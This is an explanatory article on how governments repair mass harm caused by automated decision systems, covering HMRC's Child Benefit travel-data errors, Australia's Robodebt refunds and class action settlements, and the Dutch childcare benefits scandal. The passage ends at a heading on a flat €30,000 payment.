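# Repairing the harm after automated decision systems have wronged thousands of people

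## How one automated error becomes thousands, and what repair can mean

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Governments use such systems to calculate welfare payments, choose which tax returns to inspect and look for fraud. Companies use them to keep accounts that later serve as proof of who owes what. They are usually cheaper and more consistent than officials working by hand. But because they are consistent, a fault in a rule, statistical model or stored record makes every decision that depends on it go wrong in the same way. In a mass error, thousands of people lose money, benefits or their reputation because of a single mistake. Retroactive repair is whatever an authority then does to undo those decisions or remedy the damage.

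Three cases dominate the subject. Australia refunded welfare debts that its Robodebt programme had raised unlawfully. The Netherlands has been compensating parents whom its tax authority wrongly ordered to repay childcare benefit. In the United Kingdom, the courts and Parliament quashed the convictions of Post Office branch managers whom prosecutors had charged based on figures from the Horizon accounting system.

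### Three forms of automated decision

A calculation rule uses facts about a person to compute an entitlement or a debt. Robodebt's central rule spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year, which is accurate for someone on a steady wage but not for someone working casual shifts. Errors like this are easier to repair if the agency kept the inputs, because it can run a corrected rule over them and see the difference for each person.

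A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by how likely they are to be committing fraud or making a mistake. Officials investigate the people at the top of the ranking, as the Dutch tax authority did with benefit applications. Re-running a corrected model shows who should not have been investigated, but someone has to reopen the files to find out whose benefit the investigators were wrong to stop.

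When a computer record is used as evidence, people make the decision, but they treat the software's output as proof. A branch manager whose Horizon account showed a shortfall had to prove the figure false without access to the system that produced it. The true figure may not be recorded anywhere, in which case repair has to rest on a presumption about who is telling the truth.

The forms can mix, as they did in a British case from 2025. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, used border and flight data to find parents who appeared to have left the country. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reports that staff in a 2024 pilot first checked payroll records to see whether parents were still earning wages in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the payroll check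 too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland had only their outward journey recorded, so they all appeared to have emigrated.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in that rollout, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims, about 14,000, as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Dunton gives a lower count of more than 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning, presumably because the two figures use different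 dates or definitions.

### Why appeals do not reach a mass error

Officials working by hand also make mistakes, but those mistakes have separate causes. One caseworker misreads a payslip and another forgets a deadline, so correcting the first case doesn't help anyone understand the second. In a mass error the cases share a cause, so whoever finds it learns something about all of them.

The victims are badly placed to find the error. A parent in Belfast whose Child Benefit stops sees only a letter about their own claim, and may well assume that a form went missing. Only the agency's files show the pattern, and the agency has little reason to look for it while complaints arrive as separate cases.

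Appeals usually correct only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose a faulty rule produces 10,000 wrong decisions, 3% of the victims appeal, and every one of them wins. The tribunal corrects 300 decisions, and the other 9,700 stand. Unless a court rules on the method itself, the agency can treat each loss as specific to that case and keep using the rule. People who appeal are also more likely to have time, paperwork and some confidence in dealing with officials, so the uncorrected errors will tend to fall on those least able to bear them.

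In *Principles for Remedy*, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman asks British public bodies to restore the position of the complainant and, "where appropriate", of others who suffered from the same failing. This wording gives the body that made the mistake considerable discretion over whether to help the others.

### The steps of a repair

A complete repair has eight steps. Authorities often run several at once, but the order matters. An agency that begins refunds while the system is still running keeps adding to the number of people it must repay, and one that pays compensation before cancelling the debts may still be collecting them.

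| Step | Records | Legal power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | A list of the decisions that depend on it | A minister, senior official or court able to suspend it | Savings or revenue forgone |
| Find the affected people | Old decisions with their inputs; current addresses | Permission to match data between agencies | Staff to check files |
| Cancel the decisions | What each decision led to: debts, penalties, prosecutions | Power to reopen closed cases; a court or a statute for convictions | Debts written off |
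| Return what the authority took | Payment histories | Authority to refund, with interest | The refunds |
| Pay for consequential loss | Mostly the victims' own: leases, bank statements, medical notes | Authority to compensate; rules on tax and benefits | Often large, and hard to forecast |
| Restore status and reputation | Every place that holds a copy of the wrong decision | Power to make other bodies correct their files | Modest |
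| Establish responsibility | Internal advice, emails, minutes | An inquiry able to compel evidence | The cost of the inquiry |
| Prevent a repeat | Test results and error reports | A duty to check before acting against someone | Permanent extra staff time |

HMRC carried out these steps unevenly when it corrected the Child Benefit error. It told MPs in a letter that it had apologised to the families it confirmed as eligible, reinstated their awards and backdated the payments. When it relaunched the exercise in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start and gave families a month to prove eligibility before any suspension. But it paid little for consequential loss, the further harm that follows from a wrong decision. Dunton reports that by the end of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. These totals could mean that most families lost little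 beyond the delay, or that most never asked for compensation.

Delay affects finding people more than any other step, because agencies delete records. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the British State Pension, usually keeps a pensioner's file for no more than four years after death. The department therefore did not know how many dead pensioners it had underpaid. *Lessons learned* (2024), the National Audit Office's review of British compensation schemes, warns that long gaps before a scheme opens can also increase the number of people harmed and destroy the trust on which claims depend.

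A less obvious obstacle is that a scheme's legal power to pay can expire. A British scheme without its own legislation can generally spend money for only two years, and according to the same review, Parliament had to pass an Act to keep some Horizon claimants from running out of time.

### Restitution, compensation and the other forms of reparation

The most widely used vocabulary for repair comes from human rights law. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) lists five forms:

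- **Restitution** restores the victim to the original situation "whenever possible". The Assembly's examples include liberty, citizenship, family life, a place of residence, a job and property.
- **Compensation** is payment for damage that someone can assess in money, including lost earnings, lost opportunities, physical or mental harm and legal costs.
- **Rehabilitation** means medical and psychological care, and legal and social services.
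- **Satisfaction** covers public disclosure of the facts, apology, official declarations that restore a person's reputation, and sanctions against those responsible.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition** are reforms to laws, institutions and training.

The Assembly wrote these principles for gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, and stated that they create no new legal obligations. A wrong benefit decision will rarely meet that description. The list serves here as an analogy, useful mainly because it separates forms of repair that tend to be confused when the remedy is a payment.

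The most important distinction is between restitution and compensation. Restitution returns what was taken, such as money, a clean criminal record or custody of a child. Compensation is money for a loss that nobody can reverse. Refunding £1,000 to a tenant is restitution, but it doesn't reverse the eviction that followed because the tenant was £1,000 short. Even a full refund leaves some loss, because the person went without the money for months or years and interest only approximates the harm. The Ombudsman also puts restitution first, with compensation for cases where restoring the earlier position is impossible.

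Repair programmes run into trouble when they substitute one form of repair for another. A payment without an apology or a corrected record leaves the accusation in place, and people who receive only an apology still have to pay their rent arrears.

### Flat rate or individual assessment

Consequential loss is usually too varied for a simple refund, so governments set up redress schemes, which are procedures outside ordinary lawsuits for deciding who receives money and how much. A scheme can use flat-rate payments, which give everyone in a defined group the same sum without proof of individual loss, or individual assessment, which works out each person's actual loss from evidence. Many schemes fall in between, with a tariff of set sums for particular kinds of harm.

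In an invented example, a welfare agency's software counts one wage payment twice, and 10,000 people receive demands for money they do not owe. The agency has refunded what they paid, but 8,000 of them also lost £500 each in bank charges and borrowing costs, and the other 2,000 lost £8,000 each because they fell behind on the rent or sold a car they needed for work. These further losses total £20 million. The compensation scheme has 20 assessors, who each do 1,500 hours of casework a year at £50 an hour. A flat-rate claim takes two hours to check and an individual assessment takes twelve.

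| Design | Time to finish | Paid to victims | Casework cost | Errors in the awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 for everyone | 8 months | £20m | £1m | 8,000 people receive £1,500 too much; 2,000 receive £6,000 too little |
| Individual assessment for everyone | 4 years | £20m | £6m | None, if the evidence survives |
| Each person chooses | 16 months | £32m | £2m | 8,000 people receive £1,500 too much |

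The flat rate and the full assessment pay out the same amount, but the flat rate shifts £12 million from the people with the worst losses to everyone else. Letting people choose protects the worst-hit 2,000 and saves 32 months, but costs £8 million more in total than full assessment.

The six-to-one ratio of casework hours is loosely based on the Horizon scheme for managers who had sued the Post Office as a group. The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) reports that once a claim was complete, payment took an average of 147 working days with full assessment and 24 with a fixed sum. These are elapsed days rather than hours of work, so the comparison is rough. Counted from the day a person registered, the averages were 521 and 224. The ratio is smaller because much of the waiting comes before the claim is complete.

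British officials have increasingly accepted less accurate compensation in exchange for faster payment. All seven schemes in that report now include fixed sums or tariffs, and the business department running the Horizon schemes told the auditors that it accepts a greater risk of overpayment, underpayment and fraud in return. The Treasury has also accepted flat rates that exceed what some claimants would have won individually, where these rates reduce administrative costs. Fast payment can hurt victims if it is a final settlement, because they may give up the right to claim more before they know how much the error has cost them.

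Repair also depends on how much proof a scheme requires. The compensation scheme for the Windrush generation, long-settled migrants whom the British government had treated as lacking the right to live in the country, at first required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, for some kinds of loss. In October 2020 the government lowered the standard to the balance of probabilities. Payments in the following financial year were many times higher, though the government had also raised some award levels in December 2020. A scheme can go further by presuming causation, which means treating later losses as results of the wrong decision unless someone shows otherwise.

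### Application or automatic repair

A scheme can wait for victims to apply, or it can repair their cases from the authority's own records. Two corrections by the Department for Work and Pensions come close to a controlled comparison, since both concerned underpaid State Pension. Neither arose from an automated decision, but the problem of finding the people affected is the same.

In one repair effort, the Department for Work and Pensions worked from its own files. Baroness Sherlock, a minister there, explained that officials scanned the pension system, handled the resulting cases in a purpose-built, partly automated tool, and then told people what they would receive. By March 2025 the department had identified 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million, according to its *State Pension underpayments* (2025). That took about 877,500 checks, or nearly seven for each underpayment found.

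The other case concerned parents, mostly mothers, whose records lacked credits for years at home with children. The Department for Work and Pensions could not identify the victims because the government no longer held the old Child Benefit claims that would have shown who qualified. HMRC wrote to people with suspicious gaps in their records and invited them to apply. The department's *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments* (2025) lists 370,018 letters and 12,379 underpayments. The department had earlier estimated that around 194,000 people could receive corrections, according to Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach ‘vast majority’ of mothers*. Jones (2025), in *Government ‘as good as gives up’ on mothers missing millions*, reported that the department then cut its expected take-up from 90% of those eligible to 8%.

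*Exploring take-up of missing Home Responsibilities Protection* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) reports interviews with 40 women who had received the letter and not applied. Some took the letter for a scam, some did not connect it with a claim they had made decades earlier, and some could not manage the online form. The same publication describes a smaller exercise in which officials identified 58 pensioners whose records were definitely wrong. They telephoned at least those they later interviewed to urge them to apply, and only ten of the 58 failed to complete an application. The numbers are very small, but identifying the victims with certainty and phoning them seems to have worked far better than a mass mailing.

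In the invented case, an application scheme with 90% take-up misses 1,000 of the 10,000 victims, and one with 8% take-up misses 9,200. The second would look efficient, since 20 assessors could clear its 800 flat-rate claims in under three weeks. Automatic repair at seven checks per victim means opening 70,000 files, which would take the same staff 14 months at half an hour per file. It would still miss anyone whose file the agency has deleted.

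Real take-up would probably fall between those extremes. Someone who has paid a false debt knows about it, but an underpaid pensioner may not. Fear can also keep people from claiming, as it did with some potential Windrush claimants, who thought a claim might prompt the Home Office to question their right to remain.

The two choices also constrain each other. An agency's files show what it took from a person but rarely what happened to them afterwards. The agency can refund everyone and send them each £2,000 unprompted, but it cannot assess an eviction or a lost job without hearing from the person who suffered it.

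## Australia's Robodebt: refunds and two class action settlements

The Australian government ran the system popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared two sets of government records and generated a demand for money where they disagreed. Centrelink, the benefits service now run by Services Australia, issued the demands. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first of two class action settlements. Efforts to repair the harm began in late 2019 and should end in July 2028.

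### How averaging created debts

Centrelink assessed benefits fortnightly. Recipients had to report their earnings for each fortnight, and their payment fell if they earned above a threshold. The Australian Taxation Office held income figures from employers, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread these figures evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging, and compared the results with what the person had reported.

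Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
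|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

The averaged income of A$1,000 is A$900 above the threshold, which cuts the benefit by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850. She owes nothing, but the demand is for three-quarters of what she received.

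Casual workers who stay on benefit all year have the same problem. If someone earns A$2,000 in every second fortnight and nothing in between, the rule entitles them to A$600 in each of the 13 empty fortnights, or A$7,800. Averaging gives them A$150 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$3,900, and so creates a false debt for the other A$3,900.

Dividing up the annual total more carefully would not have helped, because the same total can produce different entitlements. Under the same rule, someone who earns A$26,000 in a year on benefit is entitled to A$3,900 in benefit if the money comes in evenly and A$15,000 if it all comes in one fortnight. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reported a similar legal objection, that Centrelink had to be satisfied about a particular past fortnight and an annual average could not satisfy it.

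Some people with Robodebts had under-reported their earnings and did owe money, but the tax data alone could not distinguish them from people like the woman in the example.

### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

When the two records disagreed, the system automatically sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or not enough, the system treated their reported income as wrong and used the averaged figures instead. A second letter then stated the debt. The government could collect it by withholding tax refunds, taking money from bank accounts or reducing later benefits, and it also used private debt collectors.

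The government legally needed a proper basis for a debt before demanding payment, but it treated a recipient's failure to answer as if it were evidence of a debt. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers, sometimes for periods several years earlier, and Murphy found that they often had great difficulty getting these documents. Many recipients were also among the people least able to argue with a government department.

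Some did appeal, and they won. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The government corrected the individual cases but kept averaging for another two and a half years. It did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the point for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that officials set up a system to identify tribunal decisions with wider implications and bring them to senior staff. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance welfare decisions that involved significant conclusions of law.

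### Amato and the refunds of 2020

On 27 November 2019, the government conceded a test case, *Amato v The Commonwealth*. It consented to a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid, because the information in front of the official could not show that the claimant owed that amount. Because of this concession, the court did not have to rule on everyone else's debts.

A class action already covered the others. The law firm Gordon Legal had filed it eight days earlier. The group eventually numbered about 648,000 people whom Centrelink had pursued after a mismatch letter. In an Australian class action, the outcome binds everyone in the defined group who does not opt out.

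In its February 2020 defence, the government did not dispute that averaging gave it no legal basis for a debt, but it argued that it could keep repayments from people who really had been overpaid. Acting on that argument would have required Services Australia to recalculate each case from payslips before refunding anyone. On 29 May 2020 the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, instead promised to refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, along with related interest charges and recovery fees. The government also promised to reduce to zero the debts of people who had paid nothing.

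Refunds started on 27 July, and by 16 November the government had returned A$707.9 million, or 94%, of the A$751 million it had collected. By mid-March 2021 it had also withdrawn the debts of 50,518 of the roughly 52,000 people who had paid nothing. It never collected the remaining A$1.01 billion of the A$1.763 billion it had claimed.

Several things made the refunds fast. Services Australia had records of who had paid, how much and when, which is all the information a refund requires, and it already had a way to pay most of these people. But the decision to cancel every debt that used averaging, without checking whether the person owed something after all, probably mattered most. It meant nobody had to find old payslips a second time, though some people presumably kept money they owed.

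The government made the refunds quickly once it had decided to, but someone who paid in 2016 waited about four years for the money, and the refund did not include interest for that time.

Press reports often give a larger figure for this stage. The New Daily (2023), for example, described a 2020 settlement of A$1.2 billion. That figure matches one in a Gordon Legal press release, which added the refunds and some of the cancelled debts to the A$112 million that the government agreed to pay in the class action. Murphy valued the settlement by its own terms, without the refunds, but thought it reasonable to infer that the approaching trial had contributed to the government's decision to refund.

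### The settlement of 2021

The parties settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial, and Murphy approved the terms the following June. The government had already returned most of the money, so the main outstanding claim was for interest, or the benefit the government had gained by holding the money for years. The contradictor, a barrister the court had appointed to test the proposed settlement on behalf of the group, valued this claim at between A$39 million and A$194 million. The government paid A$112 million, including legal costs.

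Services Australia used its own records to calculate each person's share, based on how much money it had taken and how long it had kept it. The accounting firm KPMG checked the results. Nobody had to register or prove a loss, though the agency needed current bank details. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, but before distribution costs, the money averaged about A$260 each for roughly 394,000 people.

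The settlement also made the refunds enforceable. Until then they had been what Murphy called "a political promise", which a later government could withdraw. The court declared the averaging debts invalid, so anyone the programme had missed, perhaps because they were abroad, could still insist on a refund.

About 202,000 group members received nothing. Some had sent in payslips at the start, so Centrelink had never used averaging to calculate their debt. Others had sent them in later, and the recalculated debt turned out to be at least as large as what they had paid. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful letters had tainted these debts too. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial, but allowed the 680 people who had objected to the settlement to opt out.

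The settlement paid nothing for consequential loss or distress. Murphy doubted that the government owed recipients a legal duty of care, so the negligence claim looked weak. Extra damages depended on proving that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful, but Murphy saw little evidence of that and thought a huge blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

Group members gave up their claims in exchange for the payment. Murphy did not decide whether these included personal injury claims, but approved the settlement on the assumption that they did. On that assumption, someone whose mental health had collapsed because of a false debt lost the right to sue without signing anything, in exchange for a payment that averaged about A$260.

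### How the Royal Commission reopened the settlement

The government that took office in 2022 set up the Royal Commission that August under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge. The commission heard from 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Holmes's account, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The claimants' lawyers did not have many of those documents when they settled.

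According to findings quoted by Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the documents showed that lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the government would calculate overpayments as before. Cabinet approved the proposal.

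This evidence supported a different legal claim, misfeasance in public office. A claimant must show that an official exceeded their powers, either knowingly or with reckless indifference, and knew the act would probably cause harm or was reckless about that risk. The claim is hard to prove, but it does not require proof of a duty of care and can lead to damages for much more than lost interest.

In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge who had seen the new documents could have found A$112 million reasonable. The appeal was due to start in August 2025, but the parties reached an agreement through mediation in July, and no court ruled on the appeal. In her announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said the deal would be the largest class action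 settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders with both sides' consent and approved the new terms. The government agreed not to reclaim the A$112 million.

The victims waited longer for most of their compensation because the first settlement came two and a half years before the inquiry reported. Their lawyers had to value the claim without the most important evidence. Once that evidence was available, the government agreed to pay an additional sum more than four times the first settlement.

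### The case for and against a general compensation scheme

Holmes had considered a compensation scheme for all Robodebt victims but rejected it, a decision that SBS, a public broadcaster, reported as a "reluctant conclusion". Holmes reasoned that Robodebt had harmed people in too many ways for one set of criteria to fit them all, and that the cost of examining each person's circumstances would be "astronomic" (quoted in The Conversation). Holmes thought it would be better to spend the money on higher benefit rates. ACOSS (2023), the national body for welfare charities, highlighted the argument that financial security gives benefit recipients the dignity that Robodebt had damaged.

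Cost is a much weaker objection to a flat-rate payment than to individual assessment. Raising benefit rates helps current recipients, most of whom may never have had a Robodebt, but not victims who have since found work or died.

The claimants responded mainly through the Knox appeal. There were also public campaigns, including the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, in which a bereaved mother asks for recognition and adequate compensation for every victim. The settlement that came out of the appeal is a partial test of Holmes's second reason. Administration can cost up to A$60 million, about 13 cents for each dollar set aside for compensation. That is expensive but not prohibitive, and it is this low only because most claimants are likely to take a fixed sum and most of the people affected never registered.

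### What the 2026 settlement pays

The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs. Claimants fall into groups based on how Centrelink calculated their debt and whether it collected any money.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Evidence for the fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt based on averaging; government collected money | A$1,750 | None |
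| Debt later recalculated without averaging; government had collected more than the new figure | A$1,750 | None |
| Debt based on averaging; government collected nothing | A$1,000 | Proof of some loss |
| Debt later recalculated; government had collected no more than the new figure | A$1,000 | Proof of some loss |
| Debt never based on averaging | None | Not eligible |
| Bereaved by a death to which a Robodebt contributed | None | Individual assessment only |

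Everyone in the first four groups can ask for individual assessment instead. The assessment covers economic loss beyond the money already refunded, up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from economic loss or physical harm, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, which compensate for particularly offensive conduct, have no cap. If the approved claims exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce them all proportionally, though the evidence before Beach suggested claimants would receive close to the full amount. Any money left over goes back to the government.

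About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average before deductions is A$3,800. Few people will receive that amount. The litigation funder's commission and a few smaller deductions reduce the average to about A$3,500, and that average combines two very different groups. For instance, if 100,000 claimants took A$1,750 each, about A$10,600 would remain for each of the other 25,000.

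SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That almost exactly equals the sum of the two settlements and all A$1.763 billion in invalid debts, so it appears to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government never collected. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, excluding the cost of administering them and of the inquiry.

Greater accuracy has slowed the repair. Payments from the 2021 settlement went out in 2022, the year after it was approved. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026), fixed payments under the new settlement are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are due to start in mid-2028. Gordon Legal, which is running the scheme, must collect evidence, assess claims, check them against one another for consistency and allow 60 days for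 people to request reassessment.

Claimants also had to register this time. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned group members that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would get no compensation. One objector argued that many victims were vulnerable and would not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had paid them without it. Beach thought registration was justified in a more complicated settlement, but accepted people who registered up to ten weeks late and reinstated 531 who had earlier opted out.

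About 34.4% of the group registered, so roughly two-thirds of the people entitled to register will get nothing from the second settlement. Beach did not treat the rate as evidence for or against the settlement, since heavy publicity should have raised it and a justified reluctance to deal with officials would have lowered it.

Services Australia could have identified most of the people due A$1,750 from its own files, as it did in 2021. But paying that amount to all 394,000 people eligible that year would have cost about A$690 million. The A$475 million would have provided about A$1,200 each, with nothing left for individual assessment. Besides simplifying administration, registration allowed the settlement to offer larger sums on the expectation that many people would not claim them.

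### The law protecting the payments and the funder's appeal

A compensation payment can reduce a person's benefit if it counts as income. Under the simplified rule used above, an A$1,750 payment counted in a single fortnight would wipe out that fortnight's A$600 benefit. Parliament therefore passed a law to exempt the payments. *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian legislation, shows that the bill entered the lower house on 10 September and passed the Senate on 17 September. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government designed it to exempt the money from tax and income tests. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the payments would also be exempt from government recovery arrangements.

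Services Australia tells recipients that they need not report the payment as income but must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets. The protection therefore has a gap, since saving the money could affect a benefit that depends on assets.

Omni Bridgeway, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, funded the attempt to reopen the settlement. Beach accepted that without the company the case might never have happened. Omni Bridgeway asked for 15% of the compensation, or A$71.25 million. Beach allowed A$35 million after comparing the request with the roughly A$5.9 million the company had paid or was liable to pay, much of it after mediation had removed most of the risk. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company was appealing.

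The A$36.25 million in dispute would come out of the compensation fund, but most victims have little at stake in the appeal. Fixed payments would stay the same. The lawyers had already assumed a 15% commission when they estimated that individual claims would be paid at close to their full value. If that estimate is right, a larger commission would mostly reduce the amount that goes back to the government.

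### Deaths and distress

Nobody knows how many people died by suicide because of Robodebt. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, cites figures given to the Senate in 2018, according to which 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a notice. This number includes deaths from any cause, and some people in a group of this size would have died in those 27 months anyway, so it is not an estimate of the deaths that Robodebt caused. But Beach accepted that there were many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt.

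In the first settlement, bereaved relatives had no claim of their own. The second includes people who were close to someone who died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and the bereavement caused them a recognised psychiatric illness. The estate of the person who died can also recover reasonable funeral costs. Bereaved claimants have to prove both the connection with the debt and their own illness. That is a lot to ask of a grieving parent, but the administrator could hardly presume that every death after a notice was due to it.

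Two bereaved mothers spoke at the approval hearing. SBS News names Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick among the campaigners whom Beach thanked. Jarrad Madgwick took his own life in 2019 after learning of a debt. According to the petition, his mother reported the death and disputed the debt. She says the government knew he had died when it formally raised the debt and waived it on the same day, and that it later used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action. Cancelling a debt early would normally count as repair, but by her account it removed the family's route to compensation. Under the new terms, a relative can claim only if the person who died belonged to one of the groups eligible for payment.

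Victims who survived also told the court, in their 2021 objections, about harm that a refund does not repair, including anxiety, thoughts of suicide and the shame of being treated as welfare cheats. Murphy thought a formal declaration that the debts were invalid might help some of them feel vindicated. The second settlement adds money, but an objector in 2026 pointed out that many victims could not afford a doctor at the time and so have no medical records to support a claim. Beach expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents. Assessment has barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether that will be enough.

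### Official accountability

Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that his department had advised changing the law, but did not ask why, according to the proposal, this was now unnecessary. Holmes also criticised Alan Tudge, a later minister, for using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. These inquiry findings carried no penalty.

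A sealed chapter of the report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’: Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout* (2023) lists the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the public service commission and a lawyers' professional body as recipients of material from the report. The Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 and, according to BTW Media, found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and none by four others, but little admissible evidence that could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. These findings are not convictions, and the settlement means that no trial will decide whether the officials named in the misfeasance claim broke the law.

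One of Holmes's recommendations was a power to discipline officials after they have left the public service. Others would have changed Robodebt itself. The agency should generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. Automated decisions should come with a clear route to review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules behind them. Parliament should restore the six-year limit on recovering old benefit debts, which it abolished in 2016, so that people don't have to find payslips from a decade ago. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

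Beach ended the 2026 judgment by warning that generative AI would magnify the risks of automated systems, and put the responsibility on the people who design and control them. Legal reform may not be enough to prevent a repeat. Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that Centrelink resumed penalties against job seekers in October 2026, despite welfare groups' warnings about unresolved legal problems.

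## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: compensating the parents

Dutch parents who work or study can claim childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. From about 2005 to 2019 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay large sums over minor faults or treated them as fraudsters without good evidence. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. It hopes to finish compensating them by the end of 2027.

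Australia could refund most of the Robodebt money within months because one formula had created the debts and the agency knew who had paid them. In the Netherlands, rules, suspicions of fraud and software had harmed families in different combinations, so officials had to reconstruct each parent's history before they could decide what the state owed.

### What the software did and what people did

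The authority paid the benefit in monthly advances, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours. After the year ended, it calculated the final amount. It could ask for proof, such as a contract with the childminder and evidence that the parents had paid their own share of the bill. If something was missing, it often set the benefit for the whole year to zero and demanded everything back.

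In a hypothetical case, a mother's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and she should pay the other €2,000, but she can prove payments of only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the full €10,000. A proportionate rule would count the €11,500 that was provably paid, which would reduce her benefit to about €9,583 and leave her owing about €417.

Officials, not an algorithm, derived this rule from the childcare legislation, and the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld their reading for years. It did not accept until October 2019 that the law allowed a proportionate reduction.

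Officials also decided who counted as a fraudster. If they attributed a debt to "intent or gross negligence", the parent could not get a payment plan suited to her income, and the authority would not join an arrangement with her other creditors. They often applied the label without investigating the individual case. Some parents did owe the money and were harmed only by the label, because it left them unable to manage a debt they could have paid off slowly.

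The authority used the software mainly to choose whom to check. From 2013 it scored applications with a self-learning risk model that included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since ruled on 31 individual complaints against the benefits service. It found racial discrimination in 28 of them, nearly always indirect, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

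If the law had allowed proportionate corrections, a parent whom the model flagged because of her nationality would still have suffered discrimination, but she would have owed only a few hundred euros. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined different families if officials had picked files at random. Only some of the cases came from the model. In others, a special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and officials then treated the agencies' customers as suspects.

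In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. Since December 2024 she has been the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of the repair.

All this made the victims hard to find. A high score didn't prove that a parent had been harmed, and parents could be harmed without one, so officials had to check how colleagues had handled each file, sometimes more than ten years earlier.

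### The flat payment of €30,000

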